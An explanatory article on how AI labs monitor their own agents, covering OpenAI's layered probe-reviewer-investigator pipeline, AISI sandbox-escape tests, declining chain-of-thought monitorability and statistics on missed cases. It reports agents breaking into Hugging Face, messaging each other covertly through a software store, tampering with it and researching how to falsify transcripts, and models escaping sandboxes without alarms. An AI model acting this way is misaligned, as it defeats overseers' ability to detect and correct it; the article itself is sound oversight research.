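On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its own models at work inside the company. The aim is to detect misaligned or unauthorised behaviour early enough for people to step in before an incident grows. Four automated layers run before people respond: activation probes (Layer 0), a model-based reviewer (Layer 1), an investigative agent (Layer 2) and an automated investigation (Layer 3).

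The probes supply a score. The reviewer reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, if it follows the usual practice described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An investigative agent can also take its own steps, such as opening the files the suspect agent changed. The automated investigation presumably examines even more material, since some incidents involve hundreds of agents.

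Layer 0 reports a number and later layers report prose, but that prose is mostly about the transcript of what the agent wrote and did. The model's internals contribute only the Layer 0 score to the case unless a later layer also uses an activation oracle or an NLA.

The order of the layers makes sense given their costs and the volume of transcripts. Monitoring a model with another that is about as capable could double the running cost, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, whereas a probe adds almost nothing. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts.

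Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in August. If the October system has similar overhead, a reviewer that uses as much compute as the monitored model could read at most a fifth of the traffic, and that would leave no compute for the later layers. The real share may be far smaller. In Anthropic's trial of its classifiers for weapons requests, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic.

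### Replaying the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to get past the monitors. For example, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the agents' activity as unsafe. Henry quotes a more specific OpenAI estimate that its monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

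That monitoring wasn't running, so better readouts would not have helped. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards for these evaluations so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. There had been other warnings. Agents had used Artifactory, a company software store, to send each other messages in May, and their tampering with it caused an outage in early July.

The estimate is plausible, but a replay is an easier test than the original event because developers who set up a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch. Agents that researched how to falsify their transcripts for an expected scorer might also have written differently if they had known about a monitor. The estimate is about written reasoning, so it isn't evidence for the probes in Layer 0.

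Recorded incidents are scarce, too. If a monitor catches all 20 incidents in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Simulated attacks can supply many more cases, but they include only attacks that somebody has thought of.

OpenAI's account also covers how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide. Developers can create that incentive even if they don't subtract points for a high probe score. If they discard every training episode that the probe flags, the only cheating left in the training data is cheating that the probe missed, and the agent learns from it. Goodfire suggests pausing flagged runs and using the alarms to find broken environments and impossible tasks, which developers can fix before training continues. Fixing the environment seems safer than discarding episodes, because it removes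 the reward for cheating whether or not the probe would have detected it.

### Why Anthropic wants to read more than text

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how neural networks compute. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of it concerns monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

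Lindsey argues for monitoring internals because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies some causes. Better text prediction in the first stage of training and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers regard both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect the written reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

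Outside tests support the same conclusion. Taylor and colleagues report that several properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

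In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off.

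These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's actions alone. They don't show that a probe would have caught the remaining escapes, because AISI's monitor read neither activations nor written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

The primer also points out that a detection can trigger either an automated safeguard or a human review. A score and a threshold are enough for the safeguard, but a person deciding whether to withdraw a model from use needs to know what the model did and, if possible, why.

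Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation drove the decision, and a score for cheating measures neither. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written explanations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

Researchers can also use directions in the activations to test what causes a behaviour. Henry describes an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers then steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some of the directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, though in most settings the rate was 5% or less. Steering with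 random directions had neither effect. Even the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of scenarios, and Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

Lindsey adds that investigators must explain the causes of misbehaviour to the public in a form people can understand. This favours text, but readers outside the company are least able to check whether the text is right.

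### What goes missing between a score and an explanation

Suppose a million transcripts, 100 of them bad, go through a sequence of layers like OpenAI's. As in the earlier example, the probe catches 90% of bad transcripts and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. Each later layer keeps 90% of the bad cases it receives, while the reviewer, the agent and the automated investigation keep 5%, 10% and 20% of the harmless ones, respectively. These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

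| After this stage | Bad cases left | Harmless cases left | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Probes | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Reviewer | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Investigative agent | 73 | 50 | 59% |
| Automated investigation | 66 | 10 | 87% |

The people at the end would receive 76 cases, nearly all of them real, but 34 other bad transcripts would never reach them. They might therefore conclude that the system works better than it does. The later layers would dismiss 24 of the 34, which better reviewers or investigators might keep. The probe would miss the other ten, and no improvement to the later layers could recover those.

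Henry quotes Neel Nanda's argument that reading a model's internals adds value as one layer of defence if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the other layers. That is right when any layer can flag a case for investigation, but when any layer can dismiss a case, independent misses add up. The system in the table would miss only ten cases if all four layers missed the same ten. A probe is therefore a weaker safeguard when investigations can start only from its flags than when it is one of several ways to start one.

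Audits of ordinary traffic can also find bad transcripts that the probe missed, but slowly. In the example, ten bad transcripts remain among the roughly 990,000 that the probe didn't flag. Auditors who chose from these at random would have to read about a quarter of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one bad transcript.

The number of alarms is also a poor guide to how often models misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure alignment, along with fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. Suppose someone tried to estimate the share of bad transcripts, π, from the probe's alarms alone. With an alarm rate *a*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the estimate is

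π = (*a* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

In the example, *a* is 1.0089%, *d* is 90% and *f* is 1%, which gives the correct rate of misbehaviour, 1 in 10,000. Measuring *f* as 0.99%, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point, would double the estimate to about 2 in 10,000. A laboratory would therefore have to count the cases that later layers confirmed and allow for those they wrongly dismissed.

A written explanation can also hide how weak the original alarm was. A transcript the probe flags has a 0.9% chance of being bad. Suppose an NLA's explanation of the flagged activation mentions deception for 80% of bad transcripts and 20% of harmless ones. A mention of deception then raises the chance to only about 3.5%. But a reviewer who reads "the agent is hiding the bug from the user", without the score or its error rates, will probably assume the chance is much higher. If the same comment about cheating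 set off the probe and shaped the explanation, the chance may barely rise above 0.9%.

Investigators may also be biased by the alarm that prompted a case. An agent given a case because of a cheating alarm will probably ask about cheating, and an oracle may then give the answer the question suggests. Developers could measure this bias by giving the investigator harmless transcripts with false alarms attached and counting how often it agrees with the alarm.

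Which activation to explain also depends on the score. Explaining every token is impractical, so the natural choice is the token with the highest probe score. A probe that reads only an average over the transcript can't identify that token. Even per-token scores can point to the wrong place, such as a comment that mentions cheating instead of the edit that matters.

### What outsiders can check

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relied on what the agents had written. Henry found that OpenAI's own 51-page report doesn't mention activations either. As far as the reports show, nobody read the main model's internals during or after the incident.

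OpenAI told METR that this model wasn't available even to its own researchers, so nobody could recompute its activations from the transcripts afterwards. The alternative is to save readouts while the model runs. Henry considers it infeasible to keep everything a model computes, and the arithmetic supports this. A 60-layer model with 5,000 numbers per activation, at 2 bytes each, produces about 6 gigabytes of activations over a 10,000-token transcript. One probe's score at every token would take up 20 kilobytes. Scores are therefore small enough to save for every transcript, but they only measure what somebody chose to look for before the incident.

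For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading the smaller model's activations. This may miss what the closed model was doing, as may the probe that read GLM's activations to detect Gemini's lies.

Most people learn about misbehaviour only from what a company decides to publish. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes incident disclosure among its safeguards. The company's voluntary reporting scheme, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, began in September 2026 with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can describe individual cases well, but they can't include cases the monitors missed.

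Government testers also omit details. AISI reported that the newest model in its sandbox test, code-named DERWENT, escaped without triggering an alarm in 32% of its attempts, but it didn't disclose which company had made the model.

In a November lecture that Henry quotes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months is "closely held proprietary information", so the public relies on a few outside researchers to review it. Those researchers need the probe's error rates and the data behind them to check a score, and they usually need access to the model itself to check a written explanation of an activation.
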